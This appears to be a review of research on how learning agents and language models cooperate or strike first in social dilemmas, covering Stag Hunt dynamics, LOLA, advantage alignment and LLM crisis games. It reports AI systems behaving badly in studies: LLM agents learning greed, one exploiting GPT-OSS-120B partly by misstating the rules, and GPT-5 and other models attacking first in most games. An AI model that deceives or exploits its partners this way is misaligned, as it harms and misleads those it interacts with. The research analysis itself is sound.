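A high score doesn't show that an agent cooperates well with others. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest with 23 teams and 51 unfamiliar test situations. The best entries were especially likely to score well in situations that didn't require cooperative abilities such as reciprocity or following conventions. Some lower-scoring entries appeared to have more of these abilities. The winner used a hand-written policy tailored to particular games rather than a learned one.

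### Paying off a rival

Agents can also learn to tolerate a rival rather than exclude it. Anthropologists call it "tolerated theft" when people let others take some of their food because it isn't worth defending. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) observed something similar among four learners.

The agents gather fruit and greens by day and shelter around a campfire at night, when staying in the dark carries a large penalty. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step while it has both foods to eat but only 0.1 with one, so agents with different foods have a reason to trade. They can put down half a unit of food or pick up whatever is on their square, but they can't attack.

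In four of the five main runs, the agents formed two pairs that swapped food. In the fifth, one agent gathered both foods by itself, which left three others. The pink agent had greens, and the blue and orange agents had fruit. Before trading with blue, pink put down some greens and walked away. Orange went to collect them, and pink and blue then traded undisturbed.

To check that this wasn't a coincidence, the researchers took control of pink and withheld the gift. Orange then obstructed the trade and moved to grab the food that blue had put down, so the gift had been keeping orange from interfering. Similar behaviour appeared in three of ten further runs in which one food was more plentiful than the other.

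The comparison with fighting is only an analogy, because these agents had no weapon and pink could not drive orange away. If the agents had weapons, a payment would make peace more attractive to the rival by raising its *R*. It might also attract more rivals, or teach the same one to return for another payment.

### Pecking orders

Rivals can also avoid fights if one of them reliably gives way. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 separate groups of six agents on repeated games of Chicken. In each episode, the agents met in random pairs. Each agent saw only which opponent it faced, then chose "hawk" (attack) or "dove" (restraint).

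The payoffs were *R* = 0, *T* = 5, *S* = −2 and *P* = −10, so greed is 5 and fear is −8. By the same calculation as for the strike threshold, attacking is the better choice only if the opponent's chance of attacking is *below* 5/13, or about 38%. An agent therefore has reason to attack opponents who usually give way, but not those who usually attack.

The agents learned a separate response to each opponent. In each pair, one agent came to play hawk and the other dove, and these relationships formed a pecking order. The order was stable within a group but arbitrary, since all the agents started with the same abilities. The 300 groups produced 248 different orders, and only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominated B, B dominated C and C dominated A.

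In this kind of peace, the dominant agent gets 5 in each meeting and the subordinate loses 2. Their total of 3 is still more than the zero they would get if both showed restraint. This version of Chicken therefore fails the condition 2*R* > *T* + *S* and isn't a social dilemma by the definition given earlier. It is a game about who should yield, and the results may not carry over to games in which mutual restraint is best for the group.

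Agents also have to recognise each other. When Rachum and colleagues randomly replaced some of the opponents' identities with false ones, the relationships weakened, and they weakened further as more identities were replaced. An agent's aggressiveness in this game was therefore mostly a response to particular opponents, so its average attack rate would poorly predict how it treats any one of them.

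Established agents also imposed their order on newcomers. The researchers grouped two experienced agents with four untrained ones that took over the identities of former members. A newcomer that attacked a dominant agent was usually attacked in return, and both lost 10 points. After training, the newcomers' relationships *with each other* typically matched the old order in about 80% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

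## Why do learners settle into mutual attack when peace would pay more?

In the repeated games of Chicken, agents avoided fights because one agent in each pair gave way. In a Stag Hunt, both agents do best when neither attacks, but mutual attack is also stable. Game theorists call the question of which stable outcome the players reach *equilibrium selection*. For learning agents, the answer depends on their initial policies and on what they happen to try as they learn.

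### Where learning starts

Take the Stag Hunt with *R* = 4, *T* = 3 and *P* = 1. A attacks with probability *q* and B with probability *p*. Each repeatedly adjusts its own probability a little in whichever direction raises its expected payoff, which is the simplest form of *policy gradient* learning. The slope that A follows is

*p*(*P* − *S*) − (1 − *p*)(*R* − *T*),

the expected payoff of attacking minus that of holding back. It is positive when *p* is above the strike threshold and negative when *p* is below it. With *S* = 0 the slope is 2*p* − 1, and with *S* = −3 it is 5*p* − 1. B's slope is the same with *q* in place of *p*.

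Suppose both learners start with the same attack probability and change it at each step by 0.1 times the slope.

| Step | *S* = 0, start at 0.4 | *S* = 0, start at 0.5 | *S* = −3, start at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Outcome | Peace by step 9 | Balanced | Mutual attack |

When *S* is 0, a start at 0.5 is on the dividing line, and the smallest disturbance decides the outcome. When *S* is −3, the dividing line is at 0.2, so the same start leads to certain attack within three steps. Each agent then gets 1 per game instead of 4. No agent receives *S* in either stable outcome, so *S* affects the result only while the agents are still learning.

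The two learners may also start at different points. With small steps, this rule leads to peace only if their starting probabilities add up to less than twice the threshold. If both are drawn at random between 0 and 1, that happens half the time when *S* is 0 but only 8% of the time when *S* is −3. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) prove a looser upper limit, the chance that at least one learner starts below the threshold, which is 36% when *S* is −3. They also trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, on versions with *S* between −5 and −100. The agents rarely reached the better outcome, and they reached it less often the lower *S* was.

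*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes the same effect for agents that estimate how likely their partner is to cooperate, choose the best response, and revise the estimate after each game. The paper calls the set of starting points that lead to an outcome its basin of attraction. In both studies the safe choice is to gather food alone, so no agent attacks another. But the payoffs are in the same order as in a Stag Hunt between armed agents, and these learners respond only to payoffs.

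### What accidents teach

Learners have to try actions at random to find out what they are worth, and some of those actions are attacks. Suppose each agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it values more. With two actions, even an agent that prefers peace attacks with probability ε/2. In the game with *S* = −3, this makes attacking the better response whenever ε is above 0.4.

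Leibo and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. On that schedule, attacking the other learner in this Stag Hunt would pay better for the first two thirds of the decline, even against one that preferred peace. By the end, a peaceful agent would attack by accident only 5% of the time, too rarely to justify attacking it. But by then both agents would probably have learned to prefer attacking, which is the better response to an agent that attacks.

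This depends on accidental attacks doing real harm, which random shots in Gathering rarely do. Accidents mattered more in a simplified two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Tang and colleagues' agents could catch small computer-controlled cells more easily by working together, but the larger agent could then eat its partner. The agents first learned to hunt and sometimes cooperated. Then one happened to attack the other and got a big immediate reward, which made its policy more aggressive. The agents eventually stayed apart and hunted alone. The attacker learned from this accident that attacking brings reward, which is greed. Fear fits the last stage better, since keeping away protects an agent from being eaten.

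Accidents can also hide the benefits of cooperation. In one of Peysakhovich and Lerer's games, a stag chases the nearest agent and hurts any agent that meets it alone, while two agents that reach it together earn 5 points each. An agent moving at random usually meets the stag alone, so it learns to stay away before it discovers the reward for hunting together.

### The other learner as scenery

An independent learner is also handicapped because it treats its rival's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. In the game with *S* = −3, suppose both agents attack half the time, and A then cuts its attack probability to 0.1 and keeps it there. A's expected payoff immediately drops from 1.25 to 0.65, but B's slope changes from 1.5 to −0.5, so B starts learning to attack less. After ten steps B has stopped attacking, and A gets 3.9 per game.

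A never discovers this by following its own slope, which measures the effect of changing *q* while *p* stays constant. By that measure, restraint only lowers A's payoff by 0.6. Leibo and colleagues describe the assumption of independence as a kind of bounded rationality.

### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the learners while keeping the games the same. In Gathering, agents fired more when they gave more weight to future rewards or had larger neural networks. They fired less when they learned from a larger store of recent experience, a million steps instead of 100,000.

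They suggest that patience likely increases attacks because the benefit of tagging comes only later. This conjecture covers only part of what patience changes. A patient agent also cares more about the apples it would miss if its rival tagged it first, so the result is consistent with fear as well as greed.

It also goes against a standard idea about repeated games, that patience helps peace because patient players care about retaliation. Retaliation can deter an agent only if its rival's behaviour depends on past events. Leibo and colleagues' agents chose each action from what they could currently see, with no memory of who had fired earlier, so they were poorly equipped to reciprocate.

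They explain the effect of experience by saying that agents with a larger store of it get better at dodging, which benefits more from practice than aiming does. They don't qualify this claim with "likely", but they measured how often agents fired, not how well the agents dodged. Another possibility is that a larger store keeps more experience from when the rival was less dangerous, so agents take longer to learn that the rival has changed.

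Leibo and colleagues' account of network size has more support. A larger network should help most with the skill that is harder to learn, which is attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. Larger networks did make agents cooperate more in Wolfpack. If they simply made agents more selfish, they would have reduced cooperation in both games. The account is still an inference from two games, and the researchers didn't measure the difficulty of each skill separately.

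### Changing the rewards

One remedy is to make a learner *prosocial* by training it on a mixture of its own reward and the other agent's. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in a two-player Stag Hunt, making either agent more prosocial enlarges the set of starting points from which the agents learn to cooperate.

The Stag Hunt with *S* = −3 shows why. If A gives both agents' rewards equal weight, *R* and *P* stay at 4 and 1, but *T* and *S* both become 0, the average of 3 and −3. This raises A's strike threshold from 20% to 80%. With the simple learning rule used above, the chance of reaching peace from a random start changes as follows.

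| Prosocial agents | A's strike threshold | B's strike threshold | Random starts that end in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| A only | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 92% |

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's own two-player experiments, which used different payoffs and a somewhat different learning rule, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two. Even a developer who cares only about its own agent's earnings may therefore benefit from making that agent prosocial.

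Cooperation was harder to achieve in larger groups. When five agents were connected in a star, making the central one prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would cooperate, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when every agent played with every other. In a game where the least generous of five players determined how well a joint project did, the group coordinated poorly even if all five were prosocial.

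The remedy also depends on the partner learning. In the game with *S* = −3, an agent that weights the other's reward at least twice as heavily as its own never attacks, whatever the other does. A rival that is still learning will eventually stop attacking it, but one with a fixed aggressive policy will leave it with −3 in every game. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent can also be exploited in games where the partner gains by defecting.

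Tang and colleagues change the rewards only temporarily. Their method, *reward randomisation*, has four steps:

1. Draw many random versions of the game's rewards.
2. Train a pair of agents on each version.
3. Test all the pairs in the original game and pick the best.
4. Continue training that pair on the original rewards.

Agents may struggle to find peace in the original game but find it easily in a variant with different payoffs. Once both agents are peaceful, peace is stable in the original game too. For any two-player Stag Hunt, if the four payoffs are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the chance of finding the cooperative outcome is at least 1 − 0.6^*N* after *N* draws. Ten draws are enough to raise that chance above 99%, however low *S* is in the original game.

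In the version of Agar.io where losing mass carries no penalty, ordinary training produced no cooperation and an average reward of 3.3. Reward randomisation produced regular cooperation and an average reward of 8.9. It also raised attacks from 0.4 to 0.9 per episode, because the agents had learned to feed parts of themselves to each other so both could grow. The attack count therefore overstates how aggressive these agents were.

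The method requires control over both agents during training, so it can't directly help a single learner among strangers. Tang and colleagues used the varied partners it produced to train an agent that adapts. When its opponent switched from competing to cooperating halfway through a game, this agent earned 2.5 in the second half, compared with 3.6 for an agent that always cooperated and 1.1 for one that always competed. When the opponent switched the other way, the adaptive agent earned 0.7, compared with −0.2 for the agent that always cooperated and 0.8 for the one that always competed.

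### Learning that anticipates learning

Another remedy is to let the learner take account of how its rival learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of this kind called LOLA. A looks for the policy that does best after B has taken one more learning step, including A's own influence on that step, rather than the policy that does best against B as it is now.

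Applied to the Stag Hunt with *S* = −3 and both agents at 0.5, the calculation goes like this. A's ordinary slope is 1.5, towards attacking. LOLA adds the product of three numbers:

- the assumed size of B's learning step, say 0.1
- the effect of more attacks by B on A's payoff, which is −4.5
- the effect of more attacks by A on B's slope, which is 5.

The product is −2.25, so A's total slope is −0.75 and A learns to hold back. If both agents learn this way from equal starts, the dividing line between peace and attack moves from 0.2 to 0.6.

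Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma rather than a Stag Hunt, but reciprocity can make peace stable there too. Pairs of LOLA agents learned *tit-for-tat* (cooperating first, then copying the other's last move) in 81% of cases, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. The LOLA agents' average reward was −1.06, close to the −1 for full cooperation, while ordinary learners got −1.98, close to the −2 for constant defection.

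LOLA needs access to the other agent's policy or an estimate of it from behaviour. In a coin-collecting game where an agent loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to each other's policies, compared with about 60% when they used estimates. LOLA also assumes that the rival is an ordinary learner, which is wrong if the rival uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) got agents to cooperate by combining awareness of the opponent's learning with majority voting and a sovereign, so its result can't be credited to the learning rule alone.

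*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reduces the idea to a simpler rule. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. A learns from its own advantages as usual, but also from B's current advantage multiplied by a running total of A's own past advantages. A therefore becomes more likely to help B if the interaction has gone well for A so far, and more likely to hurt B if it has gone badly.

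This again produced something close to tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a seven-agent version of the commons game, five copies of the best trained agent shared the orchard with two exploiters and scored 1.63, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a trained exploiter. The best alternative method scored 0.94. These scores measure apples, so they don't show whether the agents fired less. Unlike prosocial rewards, the rule also teaches agents to retaliate, which is how they can avoid being exploited.

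More recent work suggests that agents may not need a special learning rule to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that remembered the whole game on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents played half their games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without being told which. The learners came to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when they trained only against another learner or were told whom they faced.

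Further experiments suggest that facing many kinds of partner teaches an agent to adapt during a game, which makes it open to *extortion*, in which a partner rewards it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking more than a fair share. When Weis and colleagues paired two agents that had both learned to extort, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect. This peace comes from mutual pressure between selfish agents, so it may not survive if one can permanently remove the other.

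### Training language models on social dilemmas

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that language models' habits from earlier training don't protect them from learning to defect as small networks do. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own rewards in three repeated two-player games, and all the models became greedy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the actions were labelled only A and B, every model began by earning more than the greedy reward but lost this advantage during training.

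In the game Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages about how much they value some coins and then each propose a split. Both do best over time if the coins go to whoever values them more. Ordinary training produced agents that truthfully said how much they valued the coins and then asked for all of them. Training on the sum of both players' rewards produced cooperative agents, and advantage alignment produced reciprocal ones.

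| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal | Reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

If we read *R*, *T*, *S* and *P* from the first three rows, greed is only 0.7 and fear is 10. An agent gains almost nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner but loses a lot by cooperating with a greedy one. The payoffs are therefore close to those of a Stag Hunt, although the harm comes from asking for too much rather than from an attack.

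The reciprocal agents also withstood a learner trained specifically to beat them, which ended up cooperating. The same kind of learner did exploit a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by misstating the rules that decided who valued the coins more. However, advantage alignment still produced greedy agents in two of eight training runs with Qwen, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3, broke down and produced malformed text.

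*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* provides the most direct evidence about which equilibrium language models settle into. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on a repeated Stag Hunt. In nine of ten runs, both models settled on the safe choice, and the average reward across all runs was 1.30. They then replaced one model with a "shaper", which updates its policy only after its partner has learned from several rounds of play, and so learns how its behaviour affects the partner's training. With the shaper, every run reached the cooperative outcome, and both models earned about 3.96.

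The shaper led its partner to cooperate only because cooperation also brought the shaper the most reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same method taught it to defect while its partner kept cooperating. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, a tenth of what the partner would have got from mutual defection.

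## Does reasoning about another agent's intentions prevent first strikes?

Most of the learners described so far reacted to a rival's actions without inferring its intentions. A planning agent can infer them, and if it predicts that a rival has no reason to attack, it can leave that rival alone, even if the rival could do great harm to it.

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated two civilisations in space that cannot communicate with each other. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1, which grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Civilisations differ in how fast their technology grows and when the fast phase begins, and each has only noisy observations of the other's level. A higher level lets a civilisation observe and attack from further away.

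At each step, one randomly chosen civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. Hiding makes its technology look less advanced. An attack takes effect at once, but only if the target is within reach and weaker than the attacker. A successful attack sends the target back to the start of its growth, and the target loses 1 point. The attacker gets an "attack reward", which mostly stands for a moral penalty. Kuusela and Roy call a civilisation "selfish" if this reward is 0 and "weakly universalist" if it is −0.1.

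The attacker takes nothing from its victim, so with a reward of 0 or less, greed can't motivate it. That makes the model well suited to studying fear. But a weak civilisation can't harm a strong one until it becomes the stronger of the two. The strong side therefore faces no imminent attack, which makes its own attacks preventive, though Kuusela and Roy call them pre-emptive.

We can estimate the strike threshold if we ignore discounting and the chance that the victim grows back. A weakly universalist civilisation gets 0 if peace lasts (*R*), −0.1 if it strikes (*T* and *P*) and −1 if it waits and its rival later destroys it (*S*), which gives a threshold of 10%. For a selfish civilisation the threshold is zero, so any chance of later destruction is reason enough to strike.

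### What each level of reasoning predicts

These civilisations don't learn by trial and error. Each one simulates many possible futures, predicts what the other would do in them, and picks the action with the best expected result. The prediction depends on its level of reasoning:

- A level-0 civilisation acts at random.
- A level-1 civilisation assumes that the other is at level 0.
- A level-2 civilisation assumes that the other is at level 1, and works out what such a civilisation would believe and do.

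In the first experiment, pairs of civilisations interacted for 100 steps. They very rarely attacked when the attack reward was negative. When it was positive, about half of all actions were attacks, because the stronger side attacked nearly every time it could act.

At exactly zero, the stronger side attacked on about half its turns. According to Kuusela and Roy, the weaker side was usually so far behind that the stronger side couldn't plan far enough ahead to see it as a threat. Attacking and waiting would then be worth the same to the stronger side, so much of the violence in this selfish universe may come from indifference rather than fear.

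A second set of experiments is more informative about fear. In these, the weak civilisation might soon overtake the strong one, and the researchers computed only each side's best first move. The table shows the strong side's choices.

| Attack reward | Strong side's reasoning | How often it struck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level 1 | Always |
| 0 | Level 2, motives known | Always |
| −0.1 | Level 1 | More often the surer it was that the other would overtake it |
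| −0.1 | Level 2, motives known | Never |
| −0.1 | Level 2, 50% chance that the other is selfish | 0% to 23% of the time |

The third and fourth rows differ because the strong side models its rival differently. At level 1, it expects the rival to act at random, so a rival that becomes stronger may attack it by accident. At level 2, it expects the rival to act for reasons. A weakly universalist rival that has pulled ahead would lose 0.1 by destroying a civilisation that no longer threatens it, so the strong side can safely let the rival grow.

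Doubt about a rival's motives brings back some of the danger, because a selfish rival that pulls ahead might well attack. This is a small version of the private doubts in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Doubt also led the weak side to hide more. It hid at most 8% of the time with known motives and a reward of −0.1, but 31% to 50% of the time with doubt. Hiding protects the weak side but makes it harder for the strong side to tell whether it has anything to fear.

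The evidence that doubt causes attacks is weak. The highest attack rate, 23%, has an uncertainty of nearly 25 percentage points either way, so on its own it is compatible with no attacks. The overall pattern is more convincing. Kuusela and Roy tested 16 combinations of beliefs. The strong side struck in all eight where it was more confident that the other would overtake it, and in none of the other eight. When the motives were known, it struck in none of the 16.

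### Does deeper reasoning reinforce the trap?

The paper's title says that higher-order reasoning under doubt reinforces the Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it fears the other. The experiments support only part of this. When motives were known and attacking had a cost, moving from level 1 to level 2 reasoning removed the attacks. Adding doubt while keeping reasoning at level 2 brought some of them back, so the increase came from the doubt.

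To show that deeper reasoning makes doubt more dangerous, an experimenter would have to compare reasoning levels while holding the doubt constant. Levels 1 and 2 can't be compared this way in this model, because a level-1 civilisation thinks its rival acts at random and so has no use for beliefs about the rival's motives. A comparison of levels 2 and 3 would work, but Kuusela and Roy stopped at level 2.

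Selfish civilisations that knew each other to be selfish always struck, so knowing a rival's motives did not always prevent attacks. But these experiments changed both sides' attack rewards together, so we can't tell whether the strong side struck because its rival was dangerous or because striking carried no penalty. The experiments did not test a strong civilisation that loses 0.1 reward for attacking and knows its rival is selfish. Such a civilisation should strike at least as often as one that sees only a 50% chance that its rival is selfish.

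Restraint at level 2 also depends on the rival being rational. If the rival acted at random, the more suspicious level-1 civilisation would model it more accurately.

The model also assumes that a successful attack arrives instantly and leaves nobody able to hit back. Kuusela and Roy cite an argument by Janne Korhonen that uncertainty would deter attacks between real civilisations, because the target might grow stronger while the attack is on its way, survivors might take revenge, and others might notice and decide they don't want a hostile neighbour. The model leaves out these risks, so it probably overstates how often fear leads to attack.

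### Striking only after a warning

An agent that can tell when an attack is coming doesn't need to strike everyone who might attack. Maina-Kilaas, Montañez and colleagues (2021) measured the value of this ability in *The Hero's Dilemma*. A hidden "hero" spends ten time steps near a stronger adversary, which has a 10% chance of finding it at each step. Once the adversary finds the hero, it prepares for three steps and then strikes, with a 70% chance of killing it. The hero can attack without preparing, with a 50% chance of killing the adversary, plus a bonus, normally 20 percentage points, if the adversary hasn't found it yet.

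The heroes follow fixed scripts. The table gives their survival rates when there is no surprise bonus.

| Strategy | When the hero starts to attack | Hero's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | About 60% |
| Always | At the first step | About 60% |
| Random | With a 20% chance at each step | About 60% |
| Retaliate | After the adversary has struck | About 60% |
| Intention | When the adversary starts preparing to strike | 80% |

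A rough calculation shows why. A hero that attacks immediately fails to kill half the time, and the adversary's reply kills it in 70% of those cases, so its risk of dying in the first exchange is 35%. A hero that waits for a warning faces the same exchange only if the adversary finds it, which happens in 65% of encounters, so its risk is at most 23%. With the normal surprise bonus, the immediate attacker's risk drops to 21%, which removes most of the advantage of waiting.

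The intention-reading hero survives more often because it knows when to attack, not just because it attacks less. Maina-Kilaas and colleagues tested this with a "cautious" hero that attacked as often as the intention-reader but at moments unrelated to what the adversary was doing. The cautious hero did worse than the intention-reader, and in most cases worse than the random attacker too. More adversaries also survived against intention-readers than against heroes that always attacked.

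Always attacking was the better strategy when the hero was strong, the surprise bonus was large, or the adversary was very likely to find the hero. It was also better when the adversary needed only one or two steps to prepare, which left the hero no time to act on a warning. Neural MMO is much like this, since one melee hit kills. Reading intentions helps an agent avoid striking first only if it can still act after the hostile intention becomes visible.

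The game makes the hero's problem unusually easy because the hero always reads the adversary correctly. The adversary can't read the hero at all, so neither side has to account for how the other interprets its caution.

### When the reading is wrong

An unreliable reading of another agent's intentions can cause first strikes that would not otherwise happen. In the Stag Hunt with *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *S* = −3 and *P* = 1, the strike threshold is 20%. If 10% of the agents A meets are about to attack and A cannot tell which ones, it should never strike, and its average payoff is 3.3.

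A now gets a detector that recognises 90% of attackers but also raises an alarm for 20% of peaceful agents. After an alarm, the chance that the other agent is hostile is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 33%, so A should strike. It now strikes in 27% of its meetings, and two thirds of its victims are peaceful. A's average payoff rises to 3.48, so it benefits from using the detector. But if everyone uses one, a peaceful agent has a 20% chance of being struck by another peaceful agent, and that risk alone puts it at its own strike threshold. Schelling's imperfect warning systems produce the same kind of spiral.

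An agent can also misread its partner by assuming the partner is more cunning than it is. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) studied this in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, using the same mathematical framework as Kuusela and Roy. In each of the 12 rounds of their game, a sender proposes how to split some money and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing.

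The simplest strategic sender offers less after an acceptance and more after a rejection. A receiver that reasons only about the sender's type soon discovers this and rejects offers until they improve. A more sophisticated sender can fool that receiver by pretending to make random offers, since bargaining with a random sender is pointless. A receiver that reasons more deeply recognizes the pretense and does better against the sophisticated sender.

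The same depth of reasoning is a handicap against simple senders. The deep receiver needed five rounds on average to recognise a random sender, while the shallower one needed two. The deep receiver also mistook the simple strategic sender for a random one, so it accepted low offers and never learned that rejecting them could have brought better ones. Alon and colleagues connect such errors to paranoia, but the harmful mistake here was accepting low offers too easily, so the study doesn't show that overthinking leads to attacks.

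Gurney (2026) argues in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* that artificial agents should reason about other minds only when the situation calls for it, for example when the two sides have different information and the conflict is complex. The proposal is still untested, but it fits the bargaining results.

An agent that correctly reads hostile intent can still make a mistake if it ignores what its enemy is able to do. In *The Predator's Purpose* (Maina-Kilaas, Hom and colleagues, 2021), simulated prey searched for food while predators hunted them. Prey that knew which predators were targeting them lived longest, except when the predators were less than half as fast as the prey. In that case, they kept running from predators too slow to catch them, and starved. The prey could only flee, but an armed agent could make the same error by shooting a hostile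 rival that posed no danger.

### Learning motives from behaviour

Kuusela and Roy's strong civilisation had to choose its first move before anything had reduced its 50% doubt. Agents that meet repeatedly can learn each other's motives. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built an agent for this called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values another player's payoff in proportion to how likely it thinks that player is to be a Bayesian Reciprocator too. If it can give up 1 unit of payoff so that another player gains 3, it does so when it puts that probability above one third, because three times the probability is then more than 1.

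The agent starts with a 50% belief that the other player is a reciprocator. If the other possibilities are a selfish player and an unconditional altruist, each starts at 25%. Suppose players take a random action by mistake 10% of the time. By the paper's updating rule, one generous act cuts the probability that the other player is selfish from 25% to about 2%. A refusal is harder to interpret because a reciprocator also refuses to help someone it believes is selfish, so the agent has to consider what the other player believed about it.

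In simulated evolution, Bayesian Reciprocators outcompeted simpler strategies such as tit-for-tat and kept cooperating across a wider range of error rates. In these simulations, an agent that trusts the wrong player loses 1 point and can be more careful next time. In a world where a single strike destroys its victim, the agent may not survive to learn from the mistake.

Better opponent models don't necessarily make agents more peaceful. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the most useful way to represent an opponent's intentions depends on the task. Their method, which learns to combine several representations, matched or beat earlier ones across a range of tasks. But they judged it by how well the agent performed, and an agent can also use a good prediction of its rival's next move to aim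 an attack.

### Agents that nobody has noticed

All these agents reason about rivals they know exist. Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that unseen agents could prevent the trap. Discovering one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist and that something keeps them from attacking each other. Each side would then have less reason to expect an attack.

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion. In one example, an agent *knows* that its neighbour will attack at every step after the first. The agent has a 90% chance of surviving each step if nobody attacks, the neighbour's attacks kill 99% of the time, and the agent's own strike works 90% of the time. The agent's chance of reaching the third step is 73% if it strikes and below 1% if it waits.

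An unseen agent might punish a strike or help an agent that holds back, which can make striking the worse choice even when it looks obviously better. Dam proves that, with two later steps, striking is sure to remain the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, only if the chance that an unseen agent acts is at most 44.5%. With 200 later steps, that limit falls to 3.9%. Restraint has a limit of the same kind, always below 50%, so the result doesn't favour peace over war. An agent that understands its rival's intentions perfectly still has to make some assumption about unseen agents.

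## Do language models strike first in security dilemma games and simulated crises?

Planning agents such as Kuusela and Roy's civilisations compute what a rival will do. A language model can play a security dilemma without training in that game, and researchers can compare its actions with the reasons it gives.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, two copies of a model simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends after the first period with an attack, or after ten periods if neither agent attacks, but the agents are told only that the number of periods is unknown. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numbers. From best to worst, they are attacking a restrained rival, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

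Three variations each changed one thing. One added a third agent, another told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and the last let them send public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows how many games ended in an attack, which Chupilkin calls a war. The rates for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences he reports.

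| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known ten periods | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the basic game, the choice of model mattered more than any of the three variations did on average. Of the 52 wars, 51 started in period 1.

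Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one attacker is enough to start a war. If each agent had attacked as often as in the basic game, the war rate would have risen from 65% to about 71%. It rose to 81.3%, so the agents became more aggressive. Nearly half of the total rise came from Sonnet.

### Greed, fear or both?

Chupilkin describes the game as a security dilemma and finds preemptive logic in the models' reasoning. But the payoff ranking puts *T* above *R* and *P* above *S*, which makes a single period a Prisoner's Dilemma. Attacking then gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so an attack is not evidence of fear.

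Repetition complicates this because the prompt doesn't specify whether the benefits of peace add up from one period to the next. If they do, and payoffs stop when the game ends, the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (*T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0) can produce a different game. An agent that expects just one more peaceful period after this one gets 6 from mutual restraint and 4 from attacking. Greed is then negative while fear is still 1, so the agent is in a Stag Hunt with a strike threshold of 67%.

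The models' answers seem to reflect both readings of the prompt. Sonnet wrote that attacking would sacrifice "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", which is the Stag Hunt reading. GPT-5 wrote that attacking in period 1 "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which treats the game more like a single choice. Part of the gap between the most and least warlike models may therefore come from different readings of an ambiguous prompt.

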